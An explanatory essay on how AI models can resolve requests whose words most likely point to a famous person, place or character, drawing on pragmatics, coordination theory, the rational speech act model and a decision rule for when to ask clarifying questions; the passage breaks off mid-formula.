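# How AI models should interpret underspecified requests that suggest one famous person, place or character

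## What makes a request underspecified, and what fame adds

An underspecified request is a request whose words and context do not fix a single target. Whoever receives it must still do something, which usually means acting on one of the several things that the words could fit. People put such requests to each other all day and rarely notice. They put them to AI models too, and often one of the things that fit is far more famous than the rest. Three requests show most of what can happen then:

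- "What is the population of Paris?"
- "Book me a non-refundable hotel in Paris."
- "Draw an archaeologist with a hat and a bullwhip."

In the first two requests, "Paris" nearly always means the capital of France, which has about two million inhabitants. It is also the name of a city in northeast Texas that had an estimated 25,037 inhabitants in July 2024, according to City Population's *Paris*, a page of US Census Bureau figures. If a model gives a resident of the Texan city the French figure, its answer is about eighty times too high. The second request also involves money. The third contains no name, but many readers will picture Indiana Jones, the whip-carrying archaeologist in the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark* (1981), and it isn't obvious whether the user wants him.

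### Candidates, priors and dominant referents

The *referent* of a request is the person, place, work or thing that the user has in mind. When a pupil writing about the Eiffel Tower asks about "Paris", the referent is the French capital. A *candidate* is any possible referent that fits the words of the request. Paris, Texas is a candidate in the population question, but Paris the prince of Troy is not, because a person has no population.

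The *prior* is how probable each candidate is before the model considers the wording of the request. The French capital has a higher prior than Paris, Texas, because far more people want facts about it. *Salience* is how strongly a candidate stands out visually, in the conversation or in public knowledge. Paris, Texas, stands out in the conversation after ten messages about barbecue in Lamar County, although the French city is still better known.

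A *dominant referent* is a candidate much more probable than all the others combined, usually because it is famous. The French capital is one in the population question. Any candidate with a probability above one half is more probable than the rest combined, but a dominant referent must be well above that. A model that always chooses the most probable candidate fails 45 users in a hundred when that candidate's probability is 0.55, and two when it is 0.98. Wikipedia's disambiguation guideline uses nearly the same test. It calls a topic "primary" by usage if readers who search for the term are more likely to want it than all the other topics combined, and much more likely to want it than any other single topic.

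Researchers disagree about how underspecification differs from ambiguity. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, treat ambiguity as a property of the words and underspecification as a product of the words and the context together, so the same request can be underspecified in one conversation and clear in another. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous if it has several readings, and underspecified if its meaning is clear but it lacks information needed to solve the problem, as when a patient asks about a dose and leaves out her weight. By that definition, the Paris question is ambiguous but not underspecified. The first definition suits the question better, because whether "Paris" is clear depends mostly on the context.

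The same paper argues that ambiguity tends to be easy to notice, because the competing readings are there in the request. This seems doubtful when one candidate is famous. Most people who read "What is the population of Paris?" think of only one city, so a mistaken reading can go unnoticed.

### How common such requests are

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common underspecified questions are. The researchers had a small language model label 3,824 questions, drawn from four collections used to test question-answering systems, as fully specified or underspecified. The underspecified share ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. The question in the paper's title comes from a third collection, Natural Questions. The answer key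 lists Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. Presumably the key's author meant the top English football league, while GPT-4o interpreted the question as being about the second tier, which is actually called the Championship.

These shares cover a good deal more than reference. Huang and colleagues recognise four types of underspecified question:

- A necessary part is missing ("what's the capital?").
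- A word or name has several candidates ("the Giants", who play both football and baseball).
- The perspective or level of detail is open.
- The standard is open (the "best" smartwatch).

Only the Giants type concerns reference. The Paris question belongs to two types, because even after a model settles on Paris, France, the user might want the city proper, with about 2 million people, or the metropolitan area, with about 13.3 million.

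The labels are also noisy. The labelling model's output matched existing annotations on 71% of 855 test questions, about half of them underspecified, and an expert's annotations on 77% of a smaller set of 150. Some of the FRAMES questions flagged as underspecified look mislabelled. One asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of "a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811". The model flagged it because accounts of the father's death conflict, but that is uncertainty about history rather than about what the asker meant.

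Still, fully specifying the flagged questions can improve models' answers. Huang and colleagues had one model rewrite the questions this way and a different model answer them. GPT-4o's score on the flagged part of Natural Questions, measured by word overlap with the answer key, rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. The rewriting model had seen the correct answers, so Huang and colleagues treat such gains as an upper bound.

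### What the speaker counts on

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a study of alerts to people working under time pressure, describes every underspecified message as a bet that the listener knows enough to work out what it refers to. The speaker is relying on *common ground*, which is what both people know and assume each other to know. For two people who have just introduced themselves as dentists, common ground includes the names of the teeth.

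*Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) gives an example that shows why the second half of that definition matters. Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy that night. Later Bob sees a correction in the late edition, which lists *Monkey Business* instead, and circles it. Ann sees the circled correction, but Bob doesn't know that she has. She then asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. Both of them know which film is on, but Bob will probably still think she means *A Day at the Races*, because he believes she hasn't heard about the change.

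We could keep building such cases forever, each adding another layer of who knows what about whom, but nobody checks infinitely many layers before speaking. Clark and Marshall propose that people look for one piece of evidence that settles all the layers at once. If Ann and Bob had read the correction side by side, for example, neither would need to check anything else.

Such evidence has two main sources. *Communal* common ground comes from membership of a group. Ann must believe that she and Bob both belong to the group and that everyone in it knows the thing. Any two educated Americans, for example, can assume that they both know who George Washington was. Clark and Marshall put proper names in this category, since a community tends to name the things that everyone in it knows. *Personal* common ground comes from what two people have experienced together, especially what they have said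 to each other. Once a user has told a model that she lives in Lamar County, both can use that fact for the rest of the conversation.

Fame is the widest form of communal common ground. English speakers nearly everywhere know of Paris, France, and expect other English speakers to know of it. A user can therefore foresee that the model will default to the French city, which gives a user who means the Texan one a reason to add "Texas". A high prior alone would not give users that reason. Among neighbours in Lamar County, Texas, people expect "Paris" to mean the local city, so a speaker who is travelling to the French one has a reason to add "France". The rational speech act (RSA) model expresses this kind of reasoning mathematically.

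The entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) says that the only community English-speaking chatbots share with people is that of English speakers, and that chatbots can build only limited personal common ground because they have no biographies. The second claim may be too strict, since a long conversation builds up quite a lot of common ground. But in the first message of a new conversation, a user may have little to rely on beyond what English speakers generally know, and the famous candidate is then the natural one for both sides to settle on.

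### Fame, probability and cost

The most famous person, place or character that fits a request may not be the one the user means, and even if it is, going ahead may still be unsafe.

Fame reflects what the public knows, but a model needs to estimate what one user probably means. Wikipedia's disambiguation guideline distinguishes what readers are likely to be looking for from what has lasting significance, and notes that the two can conflict, as they do for Apple the company and the fruit. It also tells editors to set aside whatever "first comes to mind". An American may think of Birmingham, Alabama, but the page titled "Birmingham" is about the English city, which is more notable and much more widely read about. Similarly, a lawyer may think of a courtroom hearing, but the page titled "Hearing" is about the sense.

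Wikipedia's editors rightly ignore a reader's location and profession, because an encyclopedia has to send everyone who types a word to the same place. A model answers one user at a time, so these details are useful to it. They can make a less famous candidate more likely to be the one the user means.

The harm a wrong guess does is separate from how likely the guess is to be wrong, and it depends on what the model does next. Suppose the same user sends both Paris requests in the same context, so the chance that she means Texas is the same in each. If the model gives her the wrong population, she notices and asks again. If it books the wrong hotel, she loses the price of a room. The second kind of case arises with models that act as agents, transferring money, sending emails or changing files, where a wrong guess can have effects that nobody can reverse.

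Not every missing detail matters. The paper *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks, has agents attempt the incomplete versions, and classifies each version as outcome-critical, divergent or benign based on how the agents behave and how much their end results differ. A version is outcome-critical if agents consistently fail without the missing information, regardless of how famous anything in the task is.

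### When the words name no one

"Paris" and "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" are both definite expressions. According to Clark and Marshall, someone who uses a definite expression has good reason to believe that the listener can readily work out a single referent. An indefinite expression such as "an archaeologist" doesn't presuppose this. *Reference Resolution within the Framework of Cognitive Grammar* (2009) describes a phrase like "a circle" as picking an arbitrary member from a set of circles, with nothing to distinguish it from the others.

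The hotel request contains both kinds. The user has one particular city in mind but leaves the choice of hotel to the model, so any decent hotel will do as long as it is in the right Paris.

The archaeologist request is harder to interpret. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use* reports the linguist Ellen Prince's view that speakers use a name or a definite phrase when they assume the hearer already knows the individual, and an indefinite phrase when they assume the opposite. A user who wanted Indiana Jones and assumed the model had heard of him would probably say "Indiana Jones", so "an archaeologist" is some evidence that the user didn't mean him. The hat and the bullwhip are evidence that the user did, since few archaeologists carry a whip. The grammar alone doesn't settle the question, because an indefinite phrase can also refer to a specific person. "A famous Hungarian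 composer born in 1811", from the vaccine question, is indefinite too, and answering that question requires working out that the composer is Franz Liszt.

The user may not want a particular individual. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026), a paper on what people leave unsaid when they describe a task to a machine, distinguishes four states of mind that apply here. The user may have a clear intention, in this case Indiana Jones, and trust the hat and whip to convey it. She may have latent preferences and discover only when she sees the picture that she did not want Harrison Ford's face. She may be delegating, in which case she accepts the model's judgement but not just any result. Or she may be indifferent, and any archaeologist with a hat and a whip will do. Only the user with a clear intention has a particular character in mind for the model to identify. The paper counts a misunderstanding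 as a failure in every case except indifference, where variation is acceptable.

### Three answers

A model can assume the most probable candidate, ask the user, or cover several candidates. If a user asks for the population of Paris, the model can reply "about two million", ask whether the user means the city in France or the one in Texas, or give both figures. A *clarifying question* is one the model asks before acting to find out which candidate the user means.

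People who favour taking the most probable candidate mainly worry about models questioning users whose meaning was plain. Those who favour asking worry that a model will confidently act on the wrong target, such as by paying for a hotel room on the wrong continent. Those who favour covering several candidates worry that a user will get a single answer and never learn that it was about something other than what they meant.

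A model can also compromise with a *default with a note*, acting on the most probable candidate and mentioning which one it assumed, as in "Paris, France, has about two million inhabitants." The available options depend on the request. A model can easily draw two archaeologists, but covering both cities with non-refundable bookings means paying for two rooms.

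## The case for taking the most probable referent

Suppose that of every 100 people who ask about a city called Paris, 90 mean the French capital and 10 mean the city in Texas. A model that always assumes France will be right 90 times, and without more information, no other way of picking a city does better. This is the simplest argument for taking the most probable candidate. It needs no theory of language, but it treats every mistake as equally bad, which people who favour asking for clarification dispute.

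The *coordination argument* is more ambitious. Its conclusion is that the model will be right more than 90 times in 100 when the request just says "Paris", because many of the people who mean the Texan city will foresee the misunderstanding and write "Paris, Texas". It goes like this:

1. Users choose words that they expect the model to understand.
2. People who have to match each other's choices without discussing them tend to settle on whatever stands out to both.
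3. A bare name therefore comes to mean the candidate that stands out.
4. A user who means a different candidate can foresee this and will add a word or two.
5. So a user who adds nothing probably means the candidate that stands out.

### Why speakers say more when they need to

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known version of the idea that speakers choose their words to be understood. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he proposed that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and he divided this expectation into maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, avoid ambiguity, and be brief.

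Under these maxims, a user can write just "Paris" to mean the French capital but needs to add more detail to mean the city in Texas.

Listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one of them hopes to visit a friend there. He asks where the friend lives, and his companion replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is too vague to be useful, so he concludes that his companion doesn't know which town. The example also shows a weakness in the coordination argument, since a speaker may leave out a detail because the listener doesn't need it or because she doesn't realize it matters.

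Grice assumed that the hearer already knows what the names in a sentence refer to before this reasoning starts. The coordination argument uses the same reasoning to work out what a name refers to.

### Why people settle on what stands out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described puzzles in which people win only if they make the same choice without communicating. When he asked people to name heads or tails, 36 said heads and six said tails. When he asked where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they hadn't agreed on a place, more than half picked Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone picked noon as the time. Schelling called his sample unscientific and suspected that Grand Central did well because his respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive there.

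Schelling called such a solution a *focal point*. It has to be prominent, which he stressed depends on the time, the place and who the people are, and it usually has to be unique as well. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each went to a different one. A name with two about equally famous bearers, such as the football and baseball Giants, has the same problem. The coordination argument therefore works only for names with a dominant referent.

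In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis argued that an option often stands out because people have chosen it successfully before. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents fell into the habit of letting the original caller ring back. People can rely on such a habit even if they learned it from different cases. An American driver expects a stranger coming towards her to keep to the right, although they have never watched the same traffic. Similarly, a user and a model can both expect "Paris" to mean the French capital without having read any of the same sentences.

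In Schelling's puzzle, two strangers trying to meet in New York don't care where they meet, but a user who wants the population of Paris, Texas, gains nothing if she and the model both settle on Paris, France. They need to agree on how to use the words.

Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* illustrates this kind of agreement with Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere. Revere has to organise the defence but doesn't know which way the British troops are coming. The sexton of a Boston church does know, and he hangs up one lantern if they are coming by land and two if by sea. The opposite code would work equally well if both men used it.

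Speakers could use "Paris" alone for either the French capital or the city in Texas, and add a word when they mean the other. If 90 people in 100 mean the French capital, ten have to add a word under the first convention, compared with 90 under the second. The first convention saves effort, and most English speakers already use it.

### Whether standing out is a reason to choose

Gilbert (1989) argues in *Rationality and Salience* that salience alone gives a rational person no reason to choose the salient option. She imagines two strangers whose kidnapper has put them in separate cells with four coloured buttons each. They go free if they press the same colour and die if they don't. Both have just heard a radio report about the president's birthday party, where everything will be red.

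Red obviously stands out, but Sally and Joe should each press it only if the other will. Thinking harder about each other's thinking just returns them to the same problem.

The philosopher Jane Heal argued that choosing the salient option is the only way to coordinate, or at least the most reliable one. Gilbert answers that Sally and Joe would match just as well if both pressed yellow. Red is more reliable only if people tend to press what stands out, which is a fact about human habits that neither prisoner can work out by reason alone.

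Gilbert seems to be right about this, but users aren't in Sally's position. Gilbert deliberately gave her prisoners no knowledge of how people usually behave, whereas a user who types "Paris" has a lifetime of evidence that others take it to mean the French capital. The coordination argument still holds, but it depends on that evidence. It is weaker when there is less evidence, for example when a singer who became famous last month shares a name with a long-serving senator.

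Gilbert also describes a variant in which the radio reports that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red. Red now stands out even more, but it is the one colour that neither should press. Similarly, a user might write "I don't mean the one in France", which brings the French city to mind and rules it out. What stands out is therefore usually, but not always, a good guide to what people mean.

### The most salient cat

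Lewis (1979) later proposed, in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, that "the F" refers to the most salient F, on a ranking that depends on the context. He imagines writing in a room in Princeton while a cat named Bruce dashes about, so "the cat" means Bruce. His other cat, Albert, lives in New Zealand, so to talk about Albert he has to say "our other cat" or "our New Zealand cat". The less salient cat needs the longer phrase, just as the less famous Paris does.

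The ranking changes as people talk. After several sentences about Albert, Lewis can say "the cat" and mean Albert. If he then says that the cat is about to pounce on you, he must mean Bruce again, since Albert can't pounce from New Zealand to Princeton. The ranking shifts to make what he said acceptable, which Lewis calls *accommodation*. Similarly, a user who asks how long it takes to drive from Dallas to Paris makes the Texan city more salient, because nobody can drive from Dallas to France.

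Lewis adds that speakers shouldn't rely too heavily on accommodation, since a phrase that keeps changing its referent is hard to follow. A user who switches between the two cities in one conversation, calling both "Paris", makes it hard for the model to tell which one they mean.

Lewis states his rule for descriptions, but it extends easily to names that several things share. Its main drawback for a model is that it ignores how much more salient one candidate is than another. "The cat" refers to Bruce whether he is slightly more salient than Albert or a thousand times more. A model that has to decide whether to act on a guess needs the probability that the guess is right.

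### The rational speech act model

The *rational speech act* (RSA) model is a quantitative version of the coordination argument. Frank and Goodman introduced it in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), where its predictions closely matched people's bets about which object a speaker meant.

*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), a later review by the same two psychologists, Goodman and Frank, gives a simple example of the reasoning. There are three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. The speaker, who can mention either glasses or a hat, says, "My friend has glasses." Two faces fit, but most people choose the one with only glasses. A speaker who meant the other would have mentioned the hat. The coordination argument relies on the same inference, that a user who meant the Texan city would have mentioned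 Texas.

Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets out the basic model, which has three participants:

- The *literal listener* knows what the words can refer to, but doesn't think about why the speaker chose them.
- The *speaker* chooses words by considering how the literal listener would take them and how much effort they cost.
- The *pragmatic listener* hears the words and works out what such a speaker probably meant.

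As Degen notes, the literal listener is only a device to get the reasoning started, and researchers don't usually claim that such people exist.

**The literal listener.** Let *r* be a candidate and *u* the words that the speaker might use. P(r) is the prior probability of the candidate. The literal listener's belief is:

L0(r | u) ∝ fit(u, r) × P(r)

L0(r | u) is the probability that the literal listener assigns to candidate r after hearing the words u. fit(u, r) is 1 if the words fit the candidate and 0 if they don't. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get probabilities we calculate the right-hand side for every candidate and divide each result by the total.

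Suppose the prior is 0.9 for Paris in France and 0.1 for Paris in Texas. The literal listener who hears "Paris" keeps those probabilities, because the name fits both cities. If he hears "Paris, Texas" instead, he becomes certain of the Texas city, since no other fits.

**The speaker.** The speaker's choice depends on how useful each option is for conveying what she means:

U(u, r) = ln L0(r | u) − C(u)

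S1(u | r) ∝ exp(α × U(u, r))

U(u, r) is the utility of saying u to convey r. The natural logarithm, ln, is 0 when the literal listener is certain of the right candidate and falls further below 0 as he becomes less likely to pick it. C(u) is the penalty for using the words, such as the effort of typing them. S1(u | r) is the probability that a speaker who means r says u, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

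The last symbol, α (alpha), is the speaker's rationality, meaning how consistently she picks the most useful words. At α = 0 she picks words at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always picking the most useful ones.

In this example, the cost C is 0 for "Paris" and 0.5 for both "Paris, France" and "Paris, Texas", and α is 1. Each option's weight is then the literal listener's chance of understanding it correctly multiplied by exp(−C), which is 1 for the bare name and about 0.61 for the longer names.

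- A speaker who means France gives "Paris" a weight of 0.9 and "Paris, France" a weight of 0.61. She says "Paris" with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.61), or about 0.60.
- A speaker who means Texas gives "Paris" a weight of 0.1 and "Paris, Texas" a weight of 0.61. She says "Paris" with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.61), or about 0.14.

If an extra word carries a penalty of 0.5, it is worth adding when it multiplies the chance of being understood by more than about 1.65. Adding "France" to "Paris" raises that chance from 0.9 to 1, a factor of only 1.11, while adding "Texas" raises it from 0.1 to 1, a factor of ten.

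**The pragmatic listener.** Finally, the pragmatic listener multiplies the speaker's probabilities by the prior:

L1(r | u) ∝ S1(u | r) × P(r)

L1(r | u) is the listener's belief in candidate r after hearing u. For "Paris", France gets 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54 and Texas gets 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.014. Dividing 0.54 by the sum of the two gives about 0.97, so hearing the bare name raises the listener's belief in France from 0.90 to about 0.97.

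At these rates, if 1,000 people referred to a city called Paris, 900 would mean the one in France, and about 538 of them would just say "Paris". The other 100 would mean the one in Texas, and only about 14 of them would just say "Paris". So of the 552 people who used the bare name, fewer than three in 100 would mean Texas.

### How much the bare name adds

The exact figure of 0.97 depends on made-up numbers. In this example, about 40% of the people who mean France say "Paris, France", which is surely too many. If speakers are more consistent, with an α of 4 instead of 1, that share drops to 17%. The bare name is then stronger evidence, and the listener's belief in France rises above 0.999.

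The gain also depends on how dominant the famous candidate is. Hearing the bare name raises the listener's belief in that candidate from a prior of 0.55 to only 0.58, from 0.70 to 0.79, and from 0.99 to 0.9997. The reasoning hardly helps a model choose between two candidates of similar fame, because speakers have about the same reason to say more whichever one they mean.

A model could count the same evidence twice. The prior of 0.9 describes everyone who wants either city, whatever words they use. But probabilities learned from uses of the bare name already reflect the fact that people who mean Texas tend to say so. Wikipedia's test for a primary topic also takes this into account, because it concerns readers who search for the bare term. Language models probably learn something similar from text, where "Paris" on its own usually means the French capital. Such a model might arrive at 0.97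 without reasoning about speakers, and it would be wrong to adjust the figure upwards again.

### A literal listener who knows nothing about fame

Frank and Goodman's original model leads to a different answer. Their speaker considers only how many objects a word fits, so she treats a word that fits two objects as half as specific as a word that fits one. In effect, the literal listener starts from equal odds, however famous one candidate is. Only the pragmatic listener uses the prior, when he infers which object the speaker means.

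The table compares the two versions, with the same costs and the same α as before.

| | Literal listener uses the prior | Literal listener starts from equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief in France on hearing "Paris" | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Chance that a speaker who means France says "Paris" | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Chance that a speaker who means Texas says "Paris" | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief in France on hearing "Paris" | 0.97 | 0.90 |

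With equal odds, a speaker who means France has as much reason to add a word as one who means Texas. Both use the bare name equally often, so hearing it leaves the pragmatic listener's belief at 0.90. Frank and Goodman's exact formula, which has no penalty for extra words, gives both speakers a one-third chance of saying "Paris" and leads to the same 0.90. The bare name is evidence for the famous city only if speakers expect listeners to think of that city first.

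According to Degen, Rational Speech Act (RSA) models differ on whether the literal listener uses the prior. Goodman and Frank's review gives this listener the prior, while the textbook chapter *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* recommends equal odds when the priors are uneven.

For fame, the version in which the speaker uses the prior seems more plausible. Frank and Goodman describe their prior as capturing knowledge that speaker and listener share, so it is a little odd that their speaker ignores it. A speaker might well overlook that one shape in a display catches the eye more than another, but is less likely to overlook that Paris, France, is famous. Experiments would be needed to find out whether people take fame into account when they choose their words.

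A model that wrongly treats the bare name "Paris" as evidence for France will be too slow to notice when a user means Paris, Texas. Suppose the model should start with a 0.90 probability that the user means France, but counting the name as evidence raises this to 0.97. The user then asks about barbecue, and such a question is three times as likely from someone who means Texas. The probability of France should fall to 0.75, but the model's estimate falls only to 0.92.

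### Where the argument fails

The coordination argument assumes that the speaker knows about the other candidate, that she and the listener agree on which one is famous, and that adding words takes little effort, but any of these assumptions can be false.

**The speaker may not know about the famous candidate.** Degen describes a similar assumption about the speaker's knowledge in the classic account of the word "some". Listeners who hear that Alex ate some of the cookies tend to conclude that he didn't eat them all, but that follows only if the speaker knows how many he ate. A speaker who saw him eat two and then left the room would say the same thing.

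The argument still holds if the speaker hasn't heard of the obscure candidate. Many people who say "Paris" and mean the French capital have presumably never heard of Paris, Texas.

It is a problem if the user hasn't heard of the famous candidate. This is unlikely with Paris, but it can easily happen with people's names. A Shakespeare scholar who never goes to the cinema might ask when Anne Hathaway was born, meaning Shakespeare's wife, without knowing that a film star has the same name. She sees no ambiguity, so she adds no clarification, and her question looks exactly like one from a fan of the actress.

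The Paris calculation shows how much this matters. A speaker who knows of only one Paris expects every listener to understand the bare name, and uses it with probability 0.62. If half of the people who mean Paris, Texas, knew of no other Paris, the listener's probability that "Paris" means the French city would be 0.93 instead of 0.97. If everyone knew only the city they meant, it would stay at 0.90, because the bare name would be no evidence of which city that was.

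Speakers may also know about the famous candidate but not think of it. Goodman and Frank acknowledge extensive evidence that speakers are egocentric and make mistakes, and they treat RSA as a model of what listeners assume, perhaps too optimistically, about speakers. A resident of Lamar County, Texas, who types a quick question about Paris knows there is one in France, but this knowledge won't affect her wording if she doesn't consider how the model will interpret the name.

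**The speaker and listener may disagree about what is famous.** Suppose that people in Lamar County expect "Paris" to suggest the local city with probability 0.9. By the same arithmetic as before, those who mean the Texan city use the bare name 60% of the time, and those who mean the French one use it 14% of the time. If a model starts with its usual probability of 0.9 for France and accounts for what these speakers expect, it should lower that probability to 0.68 when they use the bare name. If it treated them as typical users, it would raise the probability to 0.97. The bare name is evidence for whichever city the speaker thinks the listener will assume.

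**Extra words may take effort.** Typing "Texas" on a laptop takes a second. Adding a detail is harder for someone dictating in heavy traffic or writing in a language she barely knows. It can be harder still with people's names, because a user who wants one particular John Smith may not know which fact would identify him to the model. If the penalty for using the longer names is 3 instead of 0.5, speakers who mean Texas say just "Paris" two times out of three, and the listener gives France a probability of 0.93. As the penalty rises further, almost everyone uses the bare name whichever city they mean, and that probability falls back towards 0.90.

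## The case for asking

However carefully a model reasons about wording, it can't tell which Anne Hathaway the Shakespeare scholar means. A short question would settle it.

People who favour asking usually argue that speakers and listeners work together to establish what is being referred to. Each expects the other's help, with the listener checking anything uncertain and the speaker clarifying it. A model that silently picks one person, place or character skips that check, and the user may never learn that there were other possibilities.

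### Reference as joint work

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argue against what they call the literary model of reference, in which a speaker refers to things as if writing to a distant reader. In conversation, they say, the speaker only presents a name or description. The listener then accepts it or shows that something is wrong, and the two keep revising until both believe that the listener has understood. In one of their examples, a visitor says that she is staying until Monday. Her companion, unsure which Monday, asks whether she means a week from tomorrow, and they move on only after she says yes. Clark and Bangerter, in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, compare referring to playing one half of a piano duet.

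Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested the idea on eight pairs of students. A screen separated the partners, who had the same 12 abstract figures in different orders. One partner, the director, had to get the other to arrange the figures in the director's order, and each pair did this six times. Directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and eight in the last. The share of figures that the director simply named and the partner simply accepted rose from 18% to 84%. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater".

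Whether speakers shorten their descriptions seems to depend on the listener's replies. Clark and Bangerter describe experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer in which descriptions shrank from about ten words to two when a partner could respond. When people spoke to a tape recorder for a future listener, their descriptions didn't shrink.

These figures had no names, so they were very unlike famous people or places. In a pilot version with pictures of common animals, many directors just said "the zebra" from the start. Paris is more like the zebra than the unnamed figures, so the experiment gives no reason for a model to ask for clarification every time a user mentions a famous name.

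It better supports a narrower point. When a listener carries on without querying a reference, the speaker assumes the listener has understood. A model that replies "about two million" therefore gives the user the impression that the reference is settled, and leaves her only a number to check. Someone from Lamar County will spot the mistake, but a pupil in Norway writing about small American towns may copy it down.

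Speakers of many languages, not only American students, check for misunderstandings and repair them. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared conversations in 12 languages from eight families. The same system appeared in all of them: the listener signals a problem and the speaker fixes the original message.

### Least collaborative effort

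Checking takes work, and people try to limit that work. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose a *principle of least collaborative effort*, under which speakers and listeners minimise their combined work from the first attempt at a reference until both accept it. A speaker can describe something carefully, or offer a rough description and let the listener help fix it. A rough description makes sense when the speaker is short of time or doesn't know what the listener will recognise.

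In a recorded conversation that both papers discuss, a woman wants to mention a couple called Ford but isn't sure her friend knows them by that name. She says "Fords?" with a rising tone and waits. That one word would have been enough if her friend had known the name. Her friend doesn't respond, so she tries "Mrs Holmes Ford?" and then "the cellist?", and her friend realises who she means.

The same collaborative principle sometimes favours a guess over a question, because the aim is to minimise the two sides' total effort. Suppose a user asks for the population of Paris, the model answers "about two million", and the user replies "No, the one in Texas". The guess adds one exchange, but only in the few conversations where it is wrong. If the model asks "Which Paris?", every user has to spend a turn answering.

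How sure the listener needs to be also varies. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs say that people aim to understand each other only "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". When an acquaintance explains where he lives, a listener will check the details if she has to drive there, but not if she is making small talk at a party. Similarly, a model needs to be surer which Paris the user means before booking a hotel there than before giving its population. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs don't say how much surer, but we can work it out with a little decision theory.

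### A rule for when to ask

Let B be the benefit to the user of a right answer, L the harm to her of a wrong one, c the inconvenience to her of being asked a question, and p the probability that she means the most likely candidate.

If the model answers at once, the user gains B with probability p and loses L otherwise, so on average she gets pB − (1 − p)L. If the model asks first, she gets the right answer but pays for the question, which leaves B − c. Asking is better when B − c is the larger of the two, which simplifies to:

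(1 − p)(B + L) > c

The left side is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the damage it does. The damage is B + L because a user who gets the wrong answer suffers the loss and also misses out on the right answer.

Only the relative sizes of these numbers matter, so we can set B to 1. In the table, we also assume that c is 0.2, meaning that the burden of a question is a fifth of the answer's value. For the two Paris requests, we use the 0.97 probability from the RSA example.

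| Request | p | L | (1 − p)(B + L) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population of Paris | 0.97 | 1 | 0.06 | Answer |
| Non-refundable hotel in Paris | 0.97 | 20 | 0.63 | Ask |
| A name with two about equally famous bearers | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | Ask |

For the Paris rows, suppose a model asks 100 users which Paris they want the population of. The questions cause a total loss of 20 and prevent a loss of only 6, because three users avoid a loss of 2 each, so asking does more harm than good. For the hotel, the questions still cause a loss of 20, but they prevent a loss of 63, because three users avoid a loss of 21 each.

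Rearranging the rule gives the probability the model needs before it acts, 1 − c/(B + L). This threshold is 0.90 for the population and about 0.99 for the hotel. For the population, the dispute about bare names affects whether the model should ask. If the bare name "Paris" is evidence for the French capital, the probability is 0.97 and the model should answer. If it isn't, the probability stays at 0.90, and asking and answering are equally good.

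Counting the bare name twice can also make a model answer when it should ask. In the earlier barbecue example, the correct probability of France was 0.75, which makes the left side 0.5, so the model should ask. A model that counted the name twice would put the probability at 0.92 and the left side at 0.16, and would answer about the wrong city a quarter of the time.

When deciding whether to ask, people seem to consider both how uncertain they are and how much damage a mistake would do, but uncertainty seems to matter more. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave about 120 people scenarios such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to ask which cabinet or just open one. Across all the scenarios, ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there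 was some uncertainty rather than none, but more uncertainty didn't raise them further. Making mistakes more damaging, for example by having people break down a door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4.5 points. The situations were imagined, though, and no cabinet was more likely than another to be the right one, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when one candidate is much more likely than the rest.

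In another experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues had people choose how to answer questions such as what drinks a bar has. They modelled the choices using *expected regret*, which is how much someone stands to lose by acting now rather than with full information. This is the same quantity as the left side of the rule. In their fitted model, if a right answer is worth 1, asking becomes more likely than not once expected regret passes 0.18. That is close to the 0.2 assumed in the table, but the estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.06 to 0.30, and they did not vary how burdensome asking was.

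### When the user can see the mistake

So far a wrong answer has been final. Suppose instead that the user notices every mistake at once and corrects it in one turn, at a cost of k. She then gets the right answer in the end whatever the model does, and asking is better only if:

(1 − p)k > c

If correcting a wrong guess takes as much effort as answering a question, the model should never ask, because every user has to answer a question but only some have to make a correction. A correction may take more effort, since the user also has to read the wrong answer. If it takes twice as much (0.4 rather than 0.2), guessing is still better whenever p, the chance that the guess is right, is above 0.5. The name with two about equally famous bearers moves from "ask" to "answer", because the expected effort of correcting a guess is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, less than the 0.2 for a question.

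Users will really notice some mistakes and miss others. If they notice a share v of them, asking is better when:

(1 − p)[vk + (1 − v)(B + L)] > c

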